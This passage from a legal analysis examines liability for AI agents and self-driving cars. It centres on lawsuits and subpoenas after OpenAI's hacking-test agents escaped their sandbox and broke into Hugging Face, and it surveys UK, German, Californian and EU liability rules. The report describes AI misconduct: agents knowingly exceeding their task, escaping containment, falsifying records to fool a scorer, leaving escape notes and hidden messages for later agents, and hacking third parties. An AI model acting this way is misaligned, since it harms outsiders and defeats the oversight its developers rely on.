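### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

By early December 2026, four sets of authorities had acted, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

| Authority | Step in 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of 15 states | Letter to OpenAI, 3 August | Possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy law |
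| Alabama | Subpoena, announced 24 August | Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer law |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reported 15 October | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| California | Lawsuit, 16 November | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |

In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents in 11 categories and to protect whistleblowers. They also asked the company to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show it had the tests under control. OpenAI did not have to comply with that request because the attorneys general had no court order.

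Alabama had signed the letter and followed it with a subpoena, which OpenAI does have to answer. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) presents the break-in as a possible consumer-protection offence. Consumer-protection law is an awkward fit because Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked it. Alabama would probably find it easiest to show that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Prosecutors similarly charged Boeing and Cruise over what the companies had told regulators.

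The federal inquiry became public in late September, when Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked it to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported the subpoenas. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order, so even a successful case might cost OpenAI little at first.

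#### What California wants

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone furthest. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and for several weeks missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that it told the public it kept such tests under strict control. According to Xinhua, the company acknowledged to his investigators that it had lost control more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

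Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to return any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The size of the penalty therefore depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation:

- If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together.
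- If each of the 700 agents committed one, they would owe $3.5 million.
- If OpenAI misled a million Californians and each counts separately, they would owe $5 billion.

The last method has some precedent. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation. But this method would punish OpenAI for what the company told people about its tests, so the fine would be no smaller if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face would receive none of the money.

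The public nuisance claim targets the testing more directly. California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. Its courts have accepted broad nuisance claims, including one against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to the sale of opioids. OpenAI could argue that its agents mainly harmed one company and that no nuisance remains because OpenAI has since secured its tests. Bonta's best answer is the 80 losses of control, if he can show that they endangered outsiders.

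An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that California appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Attorney General Bonta. Bonta disputes that the company cooperated and accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

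The complaint about being singled out has some merit as a point about incentives. OpenAI let outside researchers read more than a thousand of its agents' transcripts, and METR itself worried that publishing what they contained might discourage other developers from doing the same. But the complaint is a poor legal defence, because a court can find an entire industry's usual practice careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs then had them.

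#### Why California's AI safety law did not apply

A California law on the most powerful AI models had been in force since January 2026, but it apparently did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

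The second reason is open to argument. The exclusion is in a part of the law about models that deceive their own developers, and it covers tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and METR found agents trying to falsify the record of what they had done. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, apparently not OpenAI's staff. The state would also have to show that their deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

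Even if the law had applied, the maximum fine would have been $1 million per violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, a fine would have mattered mainly as a public finding that it had broken the law.

### Negligence: careful testing and careless containment

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Hugging Face's customers might also sue if the agents exposed their data. Any of them would probably claim negligence first.

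They would have a far stronger case on breach than Joan Pell. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and learned of the attack from the victim. The attack lasted days, so OpenAI, unlike Pell's supervisor, had time in which better monitoring could have limited the damage. The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories also cite press reports of earlier warnings, including an agent's notes on how later agents could escape OpenAI's restrictions.

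OpenAI's best defence is that somebody has to run such tests. Releasing a powerful model without finding out how well it could hack would be much more careless, and a test with the safeguards on would have underestimated the danger. This justifies removing the safeguards, but removing them made containment and monitoring more important, because these became the main protection for everyone else. METR did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, so its report is strong evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

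Foreseeability should not be a great obstacle to liability, especially for incidents after July 2026. A court would probably ask only whether agents told to hack might hack the wrong thing, even if OpenAI argued that nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate. California's AB 316, a 2025 statute, also prevents developers and users of an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or argue that others share the blame.

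Negligence law may not cover this kind of loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not recover lost income, because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its systems, but a company that only had to pay investigators and change its passwords might recover nothing.

In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes two changes that would help such victims. First, courts would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Second, they would borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the failure itself, such as when a new car's steering suddenly fails. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, the victim could take the case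 to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

Under both changes, Hugging Face would have to prove little more than that OpenAI's agents hacked it. This seems fair when the developer holds nearly all the evidence. It would also fill the gap that Burton and colleagues found in vicarious liability, at least for the worst conduct, without treating the agent as an employee. But a jury that sees a shocking attack and hears nothing about industry practice may find it hard to clear a careful developer, so the rule could come close to strict liability in practice. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

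### Computer trespass: who accessed Hugging Face?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a private claimant must prove. Hugging Face could probably prove every item except the first.

| Element | The Hugging Face case |
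|---|---|
| The defendant intentionally accessed a computer | Disputed, because OpenAI did not choose the target |
| It had no authorisation | Clear |
| It obtained information | Five customer datasets |
| The computer was a protected one | Clear, since this includes almost any computer on the internet |
| The loss was at least $5,000 within a year | Very likely, from the cost of the investigation alone |

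In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a provision on recklessness might solve the problem. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that switching off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside world could count as reckless. They may be right, but the recklessness in this provision concerns only the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access.

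Their precedents have the same weakness. In 1991 an appeal court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and disabled many of them. Morris had not meant to do damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's machines. In their other example, the carmaker Porsche had deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to contain its agents.

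The first appeal court to consider AI agents under the Act left the question open. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon's site through customers' own accounts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, held that the customer had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers and that Perplexity had not. According to Cooley, the judges read the statute as being about people, not software tools, but added that a company might be liable if its agent had more autonomy or contacted the website directly. In the Hugging Face case there was no customer, and OpenAI had both built the agents and set them to work. The access could therefore only have been OpenAI's, but that does not show that OpenAI intended it.

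It may help to sort such cases by how the human and the system divided the planning. Perplexity's customer decided what to buy and the agent bought it, so it is reasonable to treat the purchase as the customer's act. Axios describes a harder case from Australia, in which a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The agent chose this unlawful method, and the man may not have known about it until afterwards. At Hugging Face, humans supplied a goal and a permitted method, but the agents replaced the method and chose a new victim. The more of the plan the system supplies, the weaker the case for blaming its user and the stronger the case for looking at whoever built, tested and restricted it.

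This approach is sensible for deciding whom to sue but less useful for criminal law, because a developer may be the right defendant and still lack a guilty mind. Users could also learn to give vague instructions, since asking only for a result leaves nearly all the planning to the agent. Courts would need to treat a user who suspects what the agent will do and deliberately avoids asking as having shared the plan.

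Legislators could instead create an offence of recklessly releasing such a system. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap of this kind in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. The new offence would resemble the offence of carelessness that Abbott and Sarch prefer to punishing the AI itself. It would suit the Hugging Face case better than a trespass law that depends on who meant to enter. But prosecutors might also use it against security researchers, who release hacking tools so that others can test their defences.

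Another idea is to give the agents themselves legal duties. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, starts from a proposal that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders. Agents currently have no legal duties, so they cannot break the law. If a statute gave them duties, a court could find that an agent had breached one and hold the company responsible, much as it holds employers responsible for their employees, without anyone having to punish the software. But the agents in July recognised that they were exceeding their task and continued anyway, so a legal duty would protect people only if training made agents obey it.

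### Product liability: an experiment nobody had bought

Product liability is probably the weakest of the three routes for Hugging Face. It would have to show that OpenAI supplied a defective product and that the defect caused a kind of harm the law covers. Being a bystander would not bar the claim, as Benavides and Angulo's case against Tesla shows. But OpenAI was running an internal experiment and had not sold the test agents to anyone. At least one of the models was unreleased, and the one already on sale ran without the protections that customers get.

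If the agents did count as products, the manufacturing claim would fail for the same reason as McGee's, unless they differed from what OpenAI meant to build. A design claim is more plausible, because OpenAI could have trained its agents to stop when a task turned out to be impossible. Hugging Face would need an expert to show that this alternative existed in July 2026 and would have worked. Even then, American product law usually excludes purely financial losses, and Europe's new rules on defective software compensate only individuals.

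Product liability law fits agents and chatbots that people have bought or used. In June 2026 a user sued OpenAI for defective design and failure to warn in a separate case, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The man in Australia could make a similar claim if the gym sued him, arguing that an agent that books classes should not break into the booking system.

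### Anthropic's and Meta's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to check its own records. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some of the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

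A victim of Anthropic would have a simpler negligence case than Hugging Face would against OpenAI. Somebody set up Anthropic's tests wrongly, and a second person checking the connection might have caught the mistake, as at Knight Capital. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier that the company had at least intended. However, Anthropic has the better defence on intent, because its engineers apparently believed that the tests were cut off from the internet, so to them a break-in was an accident.

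Meta's case also involves a contractor. According to the Independent Tribune, Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm that runs security tests for it, had inadvertently given a Meta model internet access, and the model hacked another business. A victim could sue both companies and leave them to dispute how much each owes. Meta might owe nothing if it chose a competent contractor, unless a court decides that a developer cannot delegate the duty to contain a hacking model.

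The number of victims who had not noticed matters for deterrence. If a developer paid only when the victim detected the attack, and that happened one time in three, damages under Polinsky and Shavell's formula would be three times the harm. Three incidents are far too few to establish the true rate, but they show how much regulators depend on developers to report themselves. A developer that expects to be sued for reporting has a reason to look less hard for incidents. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also used a German wiki as a message board, leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and entered a non-public Australian government health portal, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The leaked images may matter most in court, because those victims were OpenAI's own customers.

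### Insurers and AI exclusions

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, though not across the whole industry. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader clause for directors' and professional liability policies, which excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures.

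Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one enormous claim. If every client rents the same model and it develops a fault, the losses all come at about the same time, and the insurer can't use premiums from unaffected clients to cover them. Excluding AI from coverage protects the insurer, but it also removes the incentive to be careful that premiums give clients. A small firm whose agent causes a large loss may then be unable to pay the victim, even if the claim is valid.

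The largest developers, by contrast, can pay many claims themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one source said the figure was much lower. Such a policy could not pay the penalties Bonta is seeking, because California forbids insurers to cover penalties or restitution in this kind of suit.

A company with a cyber policy can usually claim the cost of investigating a break-in, whether the intruder was a criminal or someone else's AI agent. The insurer can then normally sue, in the victim's place, whoever caused the loss. A developer could therefore face a negligence claim even if the head of the hacked company, like Delangue, would rather not bring one.

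## Statutes that decide in advance who pays and who is sanctioned

When a cyber insurer pays a hacked company and then sues the developer, the company doesn't have to prove who was at fault. Britain requires a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. Other legislators have also begun to decide in advance who answers for harm caused by autonomous systems, but they have chosen very different parties.

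### Britain's 2018 Act: the insurer pays first

Parliament passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act in 2018. Its first part makes a car's insurer liable to anyone injured in an accident the car causes while driving itself. The victim must show what the injury cost and that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. Even the person in the driving seat can claim, although compulsory motor insurance normally covers only the people a driver hurts.

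The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who was liable to the victim, most obviously the manufacturer. Its claim is no stronger than the victim's would have been, so it has to prove the negligence or defect that she did not have to prove. It is better placed than she was to do so, because it can pay for engineers, sees many similar crashes and can wait years for its money. If it can't prove negligence or a defect, it bears the loss and spreads it over its premiums.

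A victim who was partly to blame gets less, as in any other claim. The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting it drive itself when that was not appropriate. A policy may also exclude her injuries if she made forbidden software changes or skipped an update she knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The insurer must still pay a stranger hurt in the same crash, but can then recover the money from her as far as the policy allows. The Act does not provide for uninsured private cars, and in 2022 the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that the government deal with such cases.

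Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only in a mode where nobody needs to monitor it, which excludes driver assistance such as Autopilot. The government must also have put the vehicle on an official list, which still appears to be empty. Joan Pell could not use the Act after her accident outside the bakery because the government has not listed any delivery robots.

### The 2024 Act: a company answers for the driving

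The 2018 Act deals only with compensation. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes a company answerable to the state for how the car drives. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without a human watching the road. The government must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

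Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company of good repute and sound finances with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to standard. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. If the vehicle makes journeys with nobody ready to take over the driving, the Act also provides for a licensed operator to oversee them and deal with problems.

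The company answers for "traffic infractions", which are things the car does that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, if a person had been driving. Officials must assume that they could prove nothing about the driver's state of mind, so the definition covers running a red light but excludes offences that require knowledge or intent. Unlike the judges in *Quoine*, they never have to work out what a programmer was thinking.

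A single infraction is enough for the government to use any of these powers:

| Power | Effect |
|---|---|
| Compliance notice | The company must take steps to make similar infractions less likely |
| Redress notice | The company must make up for road users' loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance |
| Monetary penalty | The company pays the state, up to a maximum that regulations will set and may tie to turnover |
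| Suspension or withdrawal of authorisation | The car, or every car of its type, loses its permission to drive itself |

The government does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless, and it can suspend an authorisation on suspicion while it investigates. In the deterrence model, *p* should be high because the car records its own driving. *D* is unknown until the regulations set a maximum. The redress notice is an unusual power because it could bring money to people who would never sue, such as drivers stuck for an hour behind a stalled robotaxi.

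#### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Someone who sits in the driving seat while authorised software drives is the *user-in-charge*. She commits no offence through the way the car drives. Her immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and she does not do so within a set period, which must be long enough for her to prepare. It also ends if she has tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. She remains responsible for unpaid tolls and for where she leaves the car. In other respects she is legally the driver, so she must be sober and insured.

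This is a sensible response to the evidence that people are bad at supervising machines, because it no longer requires them to do so. Its weak point is the handover, when a person who has been reading for an hour has to understand the traffic around her within the period the regulations allow. After that, she can again be guilty of careless driving. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the car to deal safely with someone who fails to respond, and she keeps her immunity if the car does not.

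#### False and withheld safety information

A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information it had a duty to provide. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and the company must prove that it took all reasonable precautions. That would have been difficult for Cruise after its incomplete reports in 2023.

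Individuals can be imprisoned for up to five years, and fines are unlimited. The maximum prison term rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Prosecutors do not have to show that disclosure would have prevented the accident, but the defendant has to show that the failure to disclose no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

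Regulations may require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, that individual also commits it unless he proves that he took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Parliament dropped a similar burden of proof on senior bankers before it took effect, but kept this one. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Under the Act, the nominee must agree to the nomination but need not hold a senior post, so a company might nominate a compliance officer who has little power over what the engineers tell him and who could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

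A company cannot face both an administrative fine and a conviction for the same conduct. That is fair to the company, but a quick fine for withholding a test result would rule out prosecuting the company for the crime.

#### Investigators who do not assign blame

The Act also creates inspectors, modelled on air accident investigators, to find out why accidents happen. They can demand data, search premises under a warrant and interview a witness before the police do. Their reports may include facts from which a reader could infer blame, but may not give an opinion about it. Parliament left the question of whether courts may use the reports as evidence to later regulations. If courts may not, engineers will speak more freely, but an insurer trying to recover its money from a manufacturer would be unable to use the best account of the accident.

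### One collision under the British scheme

Suppose that in 2029, with the whole scheme in force, Joan Pell is crossing a road on a green signal when a car that is driving itself runs the red light, hits her and breaks her hip. The car's owner, Colin Reeve, is in the driving seat reading a newspaper. Pell's losses again come to £100,000.

1. Pell claims from Reeve's insurer. She shows that the car hit her while driving itself, and the insurer pays her £100,000. If she had crossed against the signal and a court thought a quarter of the fault was hers, she would get £75,000.
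2. The insurer claims the £100,000 from the manufacturer. It argues that a car that runs red lights is less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is an easier argument than Pell had against the robot. If a sudden failure of the traffic lights explains the accident, the insurer may recover nothing from the manufacturer, though Pell keeps her money.
3. Reeve is immune from prosecution for running the light and for careless driving. He has to prove that he was the user-in-charge, which the car's records should do for him.
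4. The authorised company answers for the infraction. The government orders it to correct the software and can fine it. If other cars of the type might do the same, the government can suspend them all.
5. Investigators discover that the company's engineers knew the cameras misread signals in low sun, and that the company left this out of the safety information it had to provide. A broken hip is probably a serious enough injury for the aggravated offence, so the company faces an unlimited fine and the nominated individual could go to prison.
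6. An inspector publishes recommendations about cameras and low sun, without an opinion on who was to blame.

Without the discovery in step 5, the only sanctions would be administrative, even if Pell had died. Prosecutors could not charge Reeve with causing her death by dangerous driving, and no equivalent offence covers a company whose authorised car drives dangerously. Prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter if the company's failings were gross. A company that was honest and reasonably careful would pay a penalty, but nobody would have committed a crime.

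### What is in force

None of this can happen yet, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and consultation on a draft closed only in September 2026. Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* quotes the Department for Transport's promise to implement the legislation in the second half of 2027. The previous government had hoped for driverless cars as soon as 2026. The official *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* also gives 2027, and lists the incident investigators among the things still to be developed.

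| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2026 | Permits for automated passenger services become available |
| 3 September 2026 | Uber and the British firm Wayve start carrying paying passengers in London, with drivers |
| 9 September 2026 | Consultation on the safety principles closes |
| 7 January 2027 | Restrictions on marketing terms take effect |
| Second half of 2027 | The government plans to implement the full scheme |

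The permits let a company run a taxi-like or bus-like service without the usual licences. The section of the Act on civil sanctions for breaking a permit's conditions did not come into force with the rest, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. In London the government also needs Transport for London's consent to grant one, which counts as given if the authority does not reply within six weeks or refuses without written reasons. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that the authority had promised guidance on how it would decide but had not set a date for it.

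Uber and Wayve run their London cars on ordinary private-hire licences instead of the new permits, so a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). These drivers do the same job Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe and have no more immunity than she had. Because the driver has to monitor the car, it is not "driving itself" under the 2018 Act, and a pedestrian it hits would still have to prove fault.

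The marketing rules deal with the confusion that the Florida jury heard about in the Tesla case. From January, companies may use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" to sell a vehicle to British consumers only if the government has listed or authorised that vehicle. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" contains a protected term. "Autopilot" does not, but a separate offence of confusing drivers about what a car can do might cover it once that offence is in force.

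### Germany: the keeper pays, whoever is driving

Germany needed less new law because it already had strict liability for ordinary cars. The keeper of a vehicle, usually the person who owns and runs it, must pay for injuries it causes in operation even if nobody drove badly, and can avoid liability only by showing force majeure. Legislators introduced this rule in 1909 and kept it when they legalised automated driving in 2017 and driverless operation in 2021. They also doubled the liability caps for accidents where software is driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property. Keepers must have insurance, and victims can claim from the insurer directly.

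A German victim therefore does not have to prove who or what was driving, except where her losses approach the cap. In Britain, a victim does not have to prove fault if the software was driving, but she does if a human had taken over, even two seconds before the crash. The evidence of who or what was driving is in the car's data, which the company probably holds, although the 2024 Act allows regulations that would require the company to share it with insurers.

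In both countries, the insurer pays first and must prove a defect to recover the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer's incentive to build safer cars therefore depends partly on how often insurers succeed and partly on whether buyers avoid cars that are expensive to insure.

### California: a notice in place of a ticket

California has left compensation largely to the ordinary courts. Companies with driverless cars must have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent, but a victim still has to prove that the company is liable. But the state has changed what happens when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. A traffic ticket has to be issued to a driver, so police in San Bruno could not ticket a Waymo they stopped for an illegal U-turn in September 2025.

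Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees such a violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The change implements a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, according to Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026). It is part of a set of rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes these rules as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018.

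The company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours in some cases. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026) states that a company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. After receiving the notice, the department investigates and decides what the company has to fix. If the company cannot fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (Washington Times, 2026).

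The notice of noncompliance carries no fine, and Wheelfront, a motoring site, compares it to a formal complaint. The lack of a fine matters less than it seems, because a company of Waymo's size can treat parking tickets as a price for parking where it likes. In 2024 San Francisco gave Waymo 589 of them, which cost it about $65,000. The notice goes to the department that stopped Cruise's driverless service, and it can also lead to a restriction, which is less drastic than taking a whole fleet off the road.

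The more serious weakness is that the system catches only the violations an officer happens to see, although the car's own records would show far more. The department must also be willing to act when small violations accumulate. If it never does, companies will learn that violations have little consequence, as the parents in Haifa learned from a fine of 10 shekels.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

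The European Union has focused on making it easier to sue the manufacturer. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply both for years.

A directive does not bind private companies in a member state until that state has written it into national law, and the deadline for that is also 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft bill in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there would have to sue the manufacturer under the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

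Most of Pell's difficulties would have been smaller if the pharmacy's robot had been a new model sold in a country that had adopted the directive.

| Pell's difficulty in Britain | Under the directive |
|---|---|
| The navigation program alone is probably not a product | Software is a product, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud; free software supplied outside a business is exempt |
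| The robot learned its habit after the sale | Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning, and a maker generally cannot rely on the date of sale if the defect lies in software under its control |
| Only the manufacturer understands the data | Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form she can understand |
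| Nobody can say exactly why the robot hit her | In some cases the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both |

A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the victim has established a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

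The broader rule will help claimants much more in some countries than in others. A German judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so accepting one that is merely likely would be a large concession. In Ireland, as in England, a claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, so the rule may add very little.

Victims can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. They no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, or discrimination and privacy breaches on their own. Only natural persons can claim under it, so it would not compensate a company such as Hugging Face for the 2026 break-in. Manufacturers can still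 avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence.

#### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had meant to fill part of this gap with a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022. It would have applied to negligence claims by companies as well as individuals, including claims against businesses that used an AI system but had not made it. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did, the court would have presumed a causal link between the two. Claimants could also have obtained evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal was more modest than the European Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability for operators of high-risk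 AI.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Several governments and much of the industry thought that the new product rules and the EU's AI Act were enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that companies would now face different liability rules in each country. He had a point, because someone who loses money or a job through a carelessly used AI system must still rely on whichever of the 27 national negligence laws applies. But the proposal would only have made causation easier to prove, so it would not have helped a victim in Pell's position, who could find nobody careless.

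### The case for making the enterprise pay

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the American law professor David Vladeck argues that existing law can handle most accidents with driverless cars, but that manufacturers should be strictly liable, without proof of fault, when nobody can explain the accident. He points out that the victim is innocent and that manufacturers can spread the cost through the price of the car. He also suggests treating all the firms that helped build the car as one common enterprise, so that a court need not decide whose component failed.

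Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin's *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) proposes that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles should have to compensate everyone injured through the vehicles' operation, without proof of a defect. The rule would take effect once such vehicles made up about a quarter of those on the road. The scheme resembles workers' compensation, in which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and employees give up the right to sue. It would largely replace lawsuits and limit awards for pain and suffering.

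Their argument is stronger for driverless cars than for cars driven by people. A traditional carmaker could fairly say that it did not control how people drove, but the maker of a driverless car controls how its entire fleet drives and can change that overnight. Under a negligence rule, the maker has reason to take the precautions a court would expect. If it pays for every injury, it also has reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of.

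The main objection is that strict liability could slow a technology that saves lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that human-driven taxis do £100,000 of harm per million miles and driverless taxis do £60,000. Suppose also that victims can prove negligence for half of the harm that human drivers do, but for only a tenth of the harm that software does.

| Liability rule | Human-driven taxis pay | Driverless taxis pay | Saved by switching to driverless |
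|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence for both | £50,000 | £6,000 | £44,000 |
| Negligence for people, strict liability for software | £50,000 | £60,000 | A loss of £10,000 |
| Strict liability for both | £100,000 | £60,000 | £40,000 |

In the middle row, a taxi firm would pay £10,000 more if it switched to the safer vehicles. The objection is therefore valid, and it applies to Britain's scheme as well as to the American proposals. But leaving software under the negligence rule is worse, because in the top row a firm would save money by switching even to driverless taxis that did £400,000 of harm, four times as much as human drivers do. This is the danger Burton and colleagues described.

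The best reply is the rule in the bottom row, which is roughly Germany's. The keeper pays whether a person or software is driving, so switching to software saves the firm exactly the £40,000 of harm that it prevents. In countries where human drivers are liable only for negligence, the size of the problem depends on how much of the harm those drivers already pay for. On these figures, strict liability for software discourages the switch only if human drivers pay for less than 60 per cent of the harm they cause. Courts find negligence in a large share of crashes, so drivers may already pay for more than that.

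There is evidence that liability can drive a useful product off the market. In the 1980s, several American companies stopped making childhood vaccines after a wave of lawsuits. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that pays injured children without proof of fault, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. This supports Vladeck's view that manufacturers can tolerate liability they can predict. However, the tax is the same for safer and riskier vaccines, so the fund compensates victims without rewarding safety. To do both, a scheme for driverless cars would have to charge each manufacturer according to its own accidents.

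These proposals are harder to apply to AI agents. Road injuries are easy to recognise, and one vehicle can injure only a limited number of people in a day. An agent that gives bad financial advice or leaks a document can do harm of almost any kind and size. When a customer loses money after following an agent's advice, it is often unclear whether they would have lost it anyway.

### What becomes of blame

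If Pell can collect £100,000 by showing that a car hit her, nobody has to explain in court why it did. The public has often learned what a company knew through lawsuits, as with General Motors' ignition switch. Insurers can still sue manufacturers, but the two deal with each other constantly and have good reason to settle hundreds of claims at once, in private. And if a carmaker sells its own insurance, as Tesla does in parts of the United States, the insurer may never bring a claim against the manufacturer.

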